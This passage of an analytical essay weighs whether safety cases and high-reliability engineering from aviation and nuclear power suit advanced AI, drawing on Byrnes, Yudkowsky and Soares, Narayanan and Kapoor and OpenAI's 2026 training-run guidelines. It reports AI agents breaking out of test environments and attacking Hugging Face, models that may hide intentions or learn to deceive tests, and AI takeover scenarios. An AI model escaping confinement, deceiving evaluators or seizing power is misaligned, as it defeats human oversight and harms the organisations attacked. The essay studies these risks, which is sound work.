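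Both calculations also assume that the agent's faults resemble the planted ones. If training has rewarded the agent for getting changes approved, its faults may be the kind reviewers find hardest to see. This doubt bears on the weakest claim in the case, that the agent does not try to get around the review. If that claim fails, the evidence for the other two claims is also doubtful.

OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed, during limited use by staff, in new ways that its existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures and restored limited access. Before the pause, a safety case could have accurately cited good test results and still reached the wrong conclusion.

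One way to strengthen the weak link is to break it into smaller claims that people can check separately. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models, among them Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards;
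- demanding tests and attack exercises do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- investigators could detect the reasoning behind it.

If investigators could not detect the reasoning, the absence of any recorded attempt would be weak evidence that no model had made one.

### What aircraft software can supply

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, search for hazards (using STPA, for example), and set safety requirements. They then validate the requirements by checking that they cover all the hazards. Next they specify how the system will work, verify that the finished system meets the requirements, and assemble the safety case.

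According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. Verification is slow and expensive but uses fairly simple methods, mainly code reviews, automatic analysis and testing. The accidents came from failures in validation and the steps before it, when engineers wrote requirements that did not cover a hazard. For example, the engineers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

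Learned models make both kinds of work harder. Engineers struggle to specify and verify them, as Khlaaf also argued. The developer of a general-purpose model also does not know where customers will use it, and so cannot describe that environment or search it for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that companies building products on such models must do this part of the work. The model's developer should ask which general claims about the model would most help those companies.

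The coding agent's safety case avoids some of this difficulty because it covers one product at one company. The table compares its links with those for aircraft software.

| Link in the agent's safety case | Counterpart in aircraft software | What the company cannot take from aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Context: one product, one isolated computer | Authorities approve software only as part of a particular aircraft | Nothing important, as long as the company keeps to the stated use |
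| The agent cannot affect anything outside | Aircraft computers keep programs apart so that a fault in one does not spread | Evidence that the barrier holds against a program that looks for gaps |
| Engineers and tests stop dangerous changes | Engineers review, analyse and test flight code | Evidence that reviewers can keep up with an agent's output |
| The agent does not try to get around the protections | None | A specification of the model's behaviour and a method for checking the model against it |

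Review has the closest counterpart because the agent produces ordinary code, which engineers can read and test regardless of who or what wrote it. The company could therefore strengthen its case by relying more on review and less on the agent's good behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of design, in which engineers who cannot be sure about one component should add a second that they can be sure about. Here, the second component might be a short program that rejects any change to the code that calculates doses. Protection systems at nuclear plants similarly keep pressure, temperature and flow within set limits without needing a detailed picture of the core.

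In late 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such designs in the company and government frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on attack exercises and further adjustment of the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". That criticism is now partly out of date, at least for OpenAI, whose November 2026 post describes isolation, monitoring and other layers around the model. OpenAI says it depends on these layers most during training, when it is least sure of the model's behaviour.

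Even a technically sound safety case can cover the wrong risks. Bloomfield and Rushby think the company commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul focused too narrowly on malicious users of future systems and neglected the harm that mediocre AI can do in ordinary jobs. They also warn against treating the model as the whole system. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. A safety case for the coding agent could examine the model thoroughly and still overlook the update service, which can deliver a bad change to every hospital at once.

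Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same criticism to research that seeks mathematical guarantees of safety. One such programme, guaranteed safe AI, would combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and software that checks the AI system against both. By their count, this covers three of their eight steps. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, validation or the overall safety case, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to fail. For example, a proof that the coding agent never deletes a drug warning would not help if the danger came from the lack of a warning that nobody had thought to require.

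### What AI researchers left out

The idea of safety cases for the most capable models spread through two 2024 papers, *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl and colleagues and another by Clymer and colleagues. Both cited the use of safety cases in other industries as justification. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute published sketches and templates.

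Feakins and colleagues reply that the record of other industries supports safety cases for AI only if AI researchers also adopt the methods behind that record. They mainly object that most AI safety cases concern a finished model, and argue that its release is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. In an established industry, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine maker also tests its engines, for instance against bird strikes, but it bases its claim of safety mostly on design decisions that made failure less likely. Feakins and colleagues think an AI developer should likewise justify the decisions it makes before and during training, such as changes to the training method that limit what the model can do with dangerous biology.

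Feakins and colleagues also criticise a paper by Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a company's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They think the opposite may be true, because people who work with a powerful system they cannot see into depend more on a careful organisation. Another group of researchers dismissed safety cases, believing that they let a developer stop testing after making one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading, since the British defence ministry requires people to keep reassessing equipment until they retire it.

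*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that new safety practices for the most capable models often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it.

But a departure from established practice is a fault only if the established practice would work. Engine makers can rely on design decisions because they know what each one does, such as how much stress a thicker blade will bear. AI developers know much less about the effects of their decisions. A developer who removes dangerous biology papers from the training text may still have to test the model to find out what it can do. Until researchers can predict the effects of training decisions more accurately, a record of those decisions will be weaker evidence for an AI model than for an engine. Investigators could still use the record to look for causes when something went wrong.

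### When the case becomes paperwork

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems, its manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise and missed the danger that escaping fuel could reach a very hot pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the deaths.

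The Nimrod safety case used the aircraft's record, which was accurate, as a reason not to look hard for hazards. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". AI developers face the same temptation after several releases without a disaster. They have less excuse, because each new model differs from the last far more than a Nimrod did from one year to the next.

Deadlines add to the temptation. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed quickly so the company could release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies. An OpenAI spokesman said the company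 takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases" that would concentrate on what could go wrong. The defence ministry considered the idea and rejected it. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues recommended that reviewers of AI systems read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case. But that objection concerns only the original purpose of risk cases, and reviewers might still benefit from reading the best argument against a system alongside the best argument for it.

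The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further. He thinks writing safety cases harms people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint fits the AI versions better than the original practice. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the safety case but make it more rigorous. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the people writing the case have to keep looking for doubts until none remains that could overturn the conclusion, and be explicit about their confidence and the biases in their judgement. Reviewers demand more confidence for more serious decisions.

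All these remedies depend on someone who is willing to raise a doubt and has enough power that others must answer it.

### Safety cases for training runs

Most of the 2024 proposals concerned the decision to release a model, but agents can now do harm before release. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

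OpenAI turned this into a general proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

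Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. After a training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. During the run, training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company pauses every affected run.

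These rules address some of what went wrong with the Nimrod, because the company assigns someone to doubt the case and gives several people the power to act on those doubts. The dissent report could still become a formality, as the experiments on devil's advocates suggest. The dissenter and the leaders with a veto also all work for the company that wants the run to continue. The automatic pause is more promising because the company has agreed to it in advance.

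Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), thinks full use of the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto each, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. But he doubts that all the measures on the list together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list of good measures can become the kind of checklist that safety cases were meant to replace. The training team still has to explain why these measures are enough for this model and which failures they would not stop.

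The September guidelines also had a limited scope, covering reinforcement learning but not the use of a model by staff or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. This is closer to the continuous process that Feakins and colleagues want, though they warn that separate cases for separate stages can hide how a decision at one stage affects the next.

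Outsiders will see some of the evidence. OpenAI says the work of its four outside assessors complements its safety cases. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said outside evaluators would have the same access as employees.

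OpenAI has since proposed shared rules for all developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached an agreed level of capability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the level that would trigger this check or the requirements for passing it. An aircraft maker, by contrast, knows the requirements before it applies for approval, including the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

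## The case that AI lacks the conditions the strategies need

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, doubts that anyone could write requirements like an aircraft maker's for the AI systems that worry him most. He and others who share this view accept that the methods of aviation and nuclear power work. They argue that these work because engineers already know certain things about their machines, and that nobody knows the equivalent things about advanced AI.

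### What the engineers know

From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not work on those projects and does not call himself an expert. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes what his colleagues had to know before anyone trusted their work.

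The engineers knew exactly what a device should do in every situation that mattered. A sensor, for example, had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within a stated error. They knew the conditions a device would meet, such as heat, vibration and radiation, and understood it well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts. They used the same calculations to work out which parts might fail, and therefore where they needed a spare, a wider margin or regular inspections. On this account, margins and redundancy come from understanding a machine and cannot replace that understanding.

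When Byrnes's colleagues tested a device, they took many measurements and compared them with their calculations. If the device had passed but run hotter than predicted, they would have known they had missed something. They could not test the solar probe's instrument inside the sun's atmosphere beforehand, yet it worked the first time.

Leveson (2024) gives a similar explanation for why no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Designers kept stray electricity away from the detonator, required an arming signal unlike any that an accident would produce, and chose essential parts that would fail in a fire before the protections did. They relied on simple mechanical devices, which engineers could check to a very high standard.

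Byrnes then imagines someone who owns an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The owner tells it to found and run a company that will make them $250 billion, about what Jeff Bezos made from Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos what to do in every situation, because much of Amazon's later business, such as cloud computing, did not exist until he and his employees invented it. An AI that repeated his success would do tasks that nobody can yet describe, in a world that might have changed greatly, and it would make decisions too fast for people to check. Byrnes adds that such an AI would be valuable precisely because nobody could write its instructions in advance.

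The AI's owner would therefore have neither an exact statement of its task nor knowledge of its environment. Developers already lack the third kind of knowledge, an understanding of how the system works. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, write in *The Problem* that developers can hardly even predict what the next model will be able to do.

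*IABIED Book Review*, which assesses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Getting the coin and reaching the end had required the same behaviour throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from the training scores which goal the AI had learned. They could fix this by varying the coin's position in training, but only after someone had thought to distinguish the two goals.

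### A system that has to work the first time

Byrnes still thinks AI developers need the practices of high-reliability engineering. He expects a moment when AI systems first spread through the world on their own, invent new technologies and have the chance to take power permanently. If they behave badly then, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. He knows of no other practices that give an unfamiliar system a chance of working the first time, and he calls the high-reliability practices "the bare minimum" for making the task very difficult instead of hopeless.

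So developers need practices they do not know how to apply, and Byrnes wants researchers to work out how. He guesses the specification would describe an AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, but he does not know how anyone would write or test it. He also thinks AI companies lack the skill, culture and time to do such work, and mostly lack even the desire.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) gives the views of a former ExxonMobil engineer, which are not necessarily the institute's. Companies in mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough, so the engineer thinks nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until people have learned to do it safely. By the engineer's rough estimate, a well-run American refinery accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that any one hazard will kill someone.

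The engineer compares the risk from AI with a limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Some scientists there feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and before they did the calculations, Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was above three in a million. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer guesses that an international ban would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. At best, that leaves a chance of 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit.

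These figures have much weaker support than a refinery's. Physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, whereas the survey records opinions about a machine that nobody has built. The engineer also admits that the comparison ignores AI's benefits and compares the total risk from a whole field with the yearly risk from a single hazard. But even without an accurate figure, the case for waiting holds as long as there are no good grounds for a very low one.

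### Probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. In *Resources for Chapter 10* on their book's website, they define the engineering task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. They compare this task with three older ones.

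Proponents of this case use space probes to show what happens when engineers cannot test a machine in the conditions that matter or reach it afterwards to repair it. They divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. They argue that developers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second.

Nuclear reactors illustrate four other difficulties: events happen faster than operators can react, the process amplifies itself, the margin for error is narrow, and a complex machine behaves in unexpected ways. A reactor runs steadily when each generation of neutrons is the same size as the one before. If each were 1% larger and nothing intervened, the thousandth would be about 21,000 times the size of the first. Yudkowsky and Soares fear similar growth if an AI becomes good enough to improve itself.

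The case draws on computer security because people who design secure systems face intelligent opponents who search for flaws. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might likewise look for the weakest part of the controls its developers built.

In some respects AI looks harder than any of the three. Steven Adler, in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a space agency can pay for another probe after a crash, and that nuclear engineers know exactly when a reaction starts to grow. Nobody knows where the equivalent point lies for AI. But this ignorance also weakens the comparison with reactors, because physicists have measured how neutrons multiply, while nobody has shown that AI self-improvement would run away similarly.

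Other critics think that engineering comparisons exaggerate the problem. *IABIED Book Review* notes that a rocket fails at once if someone swaps a fuel tank for a fin, but a language model often works almost as well after someone swaps two neighbouring layers. Larger models also tend to be more robust, whereas complexity usually gives a rocket more ways to fail. These facts are evidence that models keep their abilities when people disturb them. However, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that works extremely well towards a goal nobody intended, and robust abilities do not reduce that danger.

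### When imported practices become ritual

A narrower objection, which does not depend on superintelligence, came from a commenter in a discussion of *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes on what AI companies might learn from high-reliability organisations. The commenter argued that checklists help pilots and surgeons because people understand flying and surgery well enough to know what belongs on the list. AI researchers, in the commenter's view, mostly lack comparable knowledge of AI, so their checklists would be largely symbolic.

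A useless checklist can do harm. Staff who see no benefit in a slow procedure begin to skip steps. When nothing goes wrong, skipping becomes normal, and then they skip the one step that matters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* launch. The commenter expects it wherever an organisation imports practices that are expensive, do not fit the work, or cannot be rehearsed against simulated failures.

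Measuring results may not prevent this. The same commenter thinks hospitals have nearly eliminated a few errors that are easy to count, while their overall error rate remains high. An AI company could likewise complete its safety checklist and still miss its most dangerous problem.

The commenter makes an exception for practices that concern how people treat one another. Airlines put more people in the cockpit than a normal flight needs, so that someone can take over if the work suddenly increases or a colleague makes a mistake. They also learned that accidents happen when junior crew are too timid to correct the captain. AI companies could apply both lessons. The Nimrod's safety case shows that safety work can turn into ritual even in an old industry, but nobody has measured how often this happens in AI companies.

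### Stating only what must not happen

Byrnes anticipates the reply that developers need only specify what an AI must not do, and commenters on his essay develop that reply. One says that the law already limits what Bezos may do and would be a good starting point for an AI. Another recommends Leveson's methods, including STPA, because they start from unwanted outcomes and do not require a full description of behaviour.

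Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys even "don't break the law". A clever AI that is trying to get things done and follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit, the developer could replace 300 pages of rules with "Don't do bad things." This second claim is less convincing, because even a well-meaning visitor to a foreign country has to learn which side of the road to drive on, and a detailed specification could teach an AI such things. But a specification cannot supply good intentions, and Byrnes is right that these are the harder part.

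His answer also assumes that the AI itself must obey, but the pharmacy chain can protect its live database by withholding the password, whatever the agent's motives. Anton Troynikov similarly suggests applying reliability engineering to physical resources, for example by limiting an AI's computing power or building a switch that cuts electricity to its data centre. Engineers understand switches, so this one could meet all of Byrnes's conditions. But somebody has to notice in time that they should use it, and it does little good if the AI has already rented computers elsewhere. It is unresolved whether such limits could stay strict for an AI whose owner wants it to hire people, sign contracts and expand.

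### Reliability on narrow tasks

Another commenter argues that Byrnes asks too much, because car makers improve safety without predicting all of cars' effects on society. AI developers, in this view, could similarly aim for 99.99% success on particular tasks, such as resisting one type of attack. Byrnes replies that this is like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour. The tests are better than nothing, but the car might fail most or all of the time at high speed in cold rain.

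He distinguishes reliability, which is success in familiar conditions, from robustness, which is success when the conditions change. He believes developers can make language models reliable. As evidence that the models are not robust, he notes that nobody had yet made one that could withstand all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Developers would need to understand a model well enough to predict its behavior in untested conditions before they could expect it to succeed there.

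Neither side opposes having AI work on narrow tasks. A third commenter goes further and proposes keeping the most capable AI on narrow work permanently. Such an AI might write mathematical proofs that people can check, or software inside an isolated computer. As long as it stayed confined, its owners would not have to worry about untested conditions. This avoids Byrnes's objection, but companies would have to give up the profits he thinks will tempt them, since an AI that only writes proofs cannot run a business. Whether they would do so depends more on competition and law than on engineering.

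Another suggestion is to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. If 99.9% of an AI's copies behave well, they might police the rest, as honest officials do in a decent institution. That works if the copies fail for different reasons, which is doubtful when they all come from the same training.

### Whether gradual progress gives enough practice

The longest dispute is about trial and error. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that AI has improved continuously, so developers will have many chances to learn. He expects more and worse accidents well before any AI could kill everyone. He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss failed reactors and spacecraft but not the many that worked, though he grants that focusing on failures would make sense if a single threshold separated safety from disaster.

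Byrnes thinks the speed of progress is irrelevant. If people fear that a bomb of a certain power will ignite the atmosphere, they gain no safety by first testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. Physicists with a theory of how air ignites could use small explosions to measure the quantities in the theory, but without one, each safe test shows only that the bomb was too small to ignite the atmosphere.

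Yudkowsky and Soares, in online material that a commenter quotes under Barak's post, compare the problem to testing a co-worker called Bob as a possible dictator. Making him the pretend dictator of a town reveals little, because the townspeople can still overpower him and he knows it. Barak replies that developers will see many Bobs, each with a little more real power than the last, as in governing a town, then a province, then a country. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while making mistakes in everything else.

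One commenter frames this in terms of two levels of ability. Suppose that AIs above level X can reliably hide their intentions, and that AIs need a much higher level, Y, to take power. Researchers could then study deception only in AIs below X, which are bad at it, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the general difficulty as having to generalise without room for mistakes. If Y is below X, Barak is right, and some AI will reveal itself before the danger is greatest.

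Training may also lower X. MIRI's reliability engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when he needs it. Suppose developers catch a model deceiving them in a test and then train it to pass. They may have made it honest, or they may have turned an evident failure into a hidden one by teaching it to recognise the test and deceive them better.

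Neither side has shown that it is right. Another commenter notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions does not by itself make failure likely. Much depends on whether superintelligence will be a larger version of today's models. Barak expects it will be, and says that if he is wrong, people should worry less about current methods and expect superintelligence later. Byrnes doubts that an AI able to run companies alone for years will be a language model, in which case practice on language models would teach developers less about it.

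### Which parts apply to today's models

Byrnes's main example is an AI that runs a company alone, and Adler stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares are not describing the dangers of existing systems. The table compares Byrnes's example with an agent that repairs software on an isolated computer.

| What engineers need | Agent that repairs software | AI that founds and runs a company |
|---|---|---|
| An exact statement of the task | Possible for many repairs: the fault disappears and nothing else breaks | Impossible in advance, because the business does not yet exist |
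| A known environment | Mostly known: one body of code and a fixed set of tools | The wider economy, which the AI itself changes |
| Performance calculated from the parts | Not available | Not available |
| A second chance | Usually, because engineers can reject a bad repair | None, if the AI can take power and keep it |

Developers currently have no way to calculate how an AI will perform, so even for modest tasks they must rely on tests and on protections around the model. The other gaps depend mainly on how much freedom people give an AI and how capable it becomes, so Byrnes's argument does not show that isolation or code review fails for the repair agent. One commenter on his essay notes that AI companies already write long specifications for chatbots, covering matters from medical advice to weapons, and that many people find this record more persuasive than abstract arguments about the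 future. Byrnes considers those specifications a waste of time for AGI, but that does not settle whether they are useful for chatbots.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know where development will end without knowing the route, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in water will melt without tracking each molecule. People can predict this because they have often seen ice melt and understand why it does. No comparable experience or theory exists for superintelligence. Lawfare lists three questions their book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Adler is not certain of the book's conclusion either, but he argues that even a 1% or 2% chance of extinction would be far too high to accept.

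## The case that AI is a more ordinary risk

Adler's argument depends on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can meaningfully estimate. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither comparable events nor a precise theory, so they offer personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more.

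Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI is a normal technology like electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in charge. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or easy to predict. They think most harm comes from how people use AI, and that people adopt it slowly enough for institutions to respond. They want governments to prepare for harm instead of restricting who may build AI.

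### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

A company may invent a better AI method in months, but it still has to build a product, and customers then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly where errors could do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to make each round of practice on real roads safe enough to allow the next.

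One of their examples shows both why hospitals are cautious and why caution may not be enough. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests it was using information from after the diagnosis. Failures like this slow adoption, but the hospitals discovered this one by using the tool on patients.

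Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards for AI in use that engineers already know. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit. The sudden stock market crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new circuit breakers on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend narrow permissions and reversible actions, such as hiding a prescription record instead of deleting it. They have less faith in making a person approve every action, because that person tends to start approving without checking, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

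Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulators to set rules for each sector, and they cite self-driving cars as a success. Cruise, which put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But people can usually trace a crash to a car, and they have found it much harder to trace social harms to social media recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that neither markets nor regulators have dealt with those harms well.

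Narayanan and Kapoor would let AI become far more capable than it is today but limit the power that people hand over to it. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think nobody could stop a sufficiently capable AI from gaining power, so its developers must get its goals right. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well with minor ones. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to also help people detect it.

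Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can use a new AI capability without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Their case about misuse depends on whether the capability helps defenders more than attackers. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained most because they had better access to their own systems.

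Attackers also need much less reliability than employers do. Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?* reports an argument by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times that an AI becomes dangerous if it succeeds at about half of the software tasks involved in hacking. To replace a worker, it has to succeed nearly every time. If a criminal uses an AI with a 50% success rate against ten unrelated targets, the chance that it fails against all of them is less than one in 1,000. Slow adoption by employers is therefore weak evidence that harm will also grow slowly.

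Adoption may not be slow in every high-stakes setting either. Brianna Rosen, who runs a programme on technology policy at Oxford, says in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that American forces were ready to board a ship, at the risk of a confrontation with China, when they realised that an AI system had invented the intelligence behind the plan. The case concerns the kind of decision where an error would be hardest to repair, though it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who exclude military AI from their analysis.

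### Where the comparison with bombs fails

Nuclear inspectors can separate peaceful from military work because a power plant can run without bomb-grade uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that AI has no such dividing line. The same model could help a chemist design a medicine or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Like many researchers in Hatz's review, they add that software is harder to track than nuclear material and that private companies lead the field. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments two.

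These differences show that a ban on the spread of AI would work less well than the ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of them make AI harder to contain, and they do not show that it is less dangerous. Klyman and Piliero still see a physical bottleneck in advanced chips, which few countries can make. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on chips or models would delay general access to a dangerous capability by a few months at most.

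Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI accidents to accidents at nuclear power plants. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe power plants, because a plant accident would mainly hurt their own people. If AI accidents are also local, each government has a reason to prevent them. The assumption that they are local looks doubtful for agents with internet access, which can damage a company abroad as easily as one at home.

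### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed after the summer of 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that only OpenAI used. Nobody had yet adopted the model, so neither slow adoption nor rules for its users could have prevented the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted much of this in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could become good at hacking. They now think it plausible that AI will give attackers the advantage over defenders, at least for a time.

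Narayanan and Kapoor kept their main conclusion that the incidents were primarily failures of security. Computer security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the specialists that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they disagree that the problem is therefore solved, because those methods will have to improve as agents do. They think extra money would do more good if spent on AI control (protections outside the model) than on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies are run.

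With the last two proposals, they change their emphasis. In 2025 they predicted that market forces would do the most to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. But OpenAI ran the test without adequate protections even though it had customers to lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see support for their view that AI develops without sudden jumps. The agents misbehaved while they were far from able to do serious harm, they were bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence that some warnings come early. It cannot show how many agents hid their behaviour successfully, because nobody would have reported those cases.

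### A machine that its makers can open

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made an earlier, technical argument for optimism in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argued that developers have powers over a model that nobody has over a human opponent. Developers can read every number inside it, copy it, test the copies in as many situations as they like, and retrain it if they dislike the results. If they are right, intuitions from computer security and rocketry exaggerate how hard AI is to control, because defenders cannot do any of this to a hacker and engineers cannot recall a space probe to try again.

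Later evidence supports the claim that models are easy to change, but other people can change them as well as the developers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which small teams with access to a model's weights cheaply removed its safeguards. If developers publish the weights or a thief steals them, anyone with a copy can retrain the model.

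Reading the numbers inside a model has been less useful than it sounds, because researchers still understand few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to examine a model's internals among the defenders' advantages, but they say its value depends on how people design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Developers can also miss problems in a system they can fully inspect, as Epic's did when they overlooked an input to their sepsis tool that made their own tests worthless.

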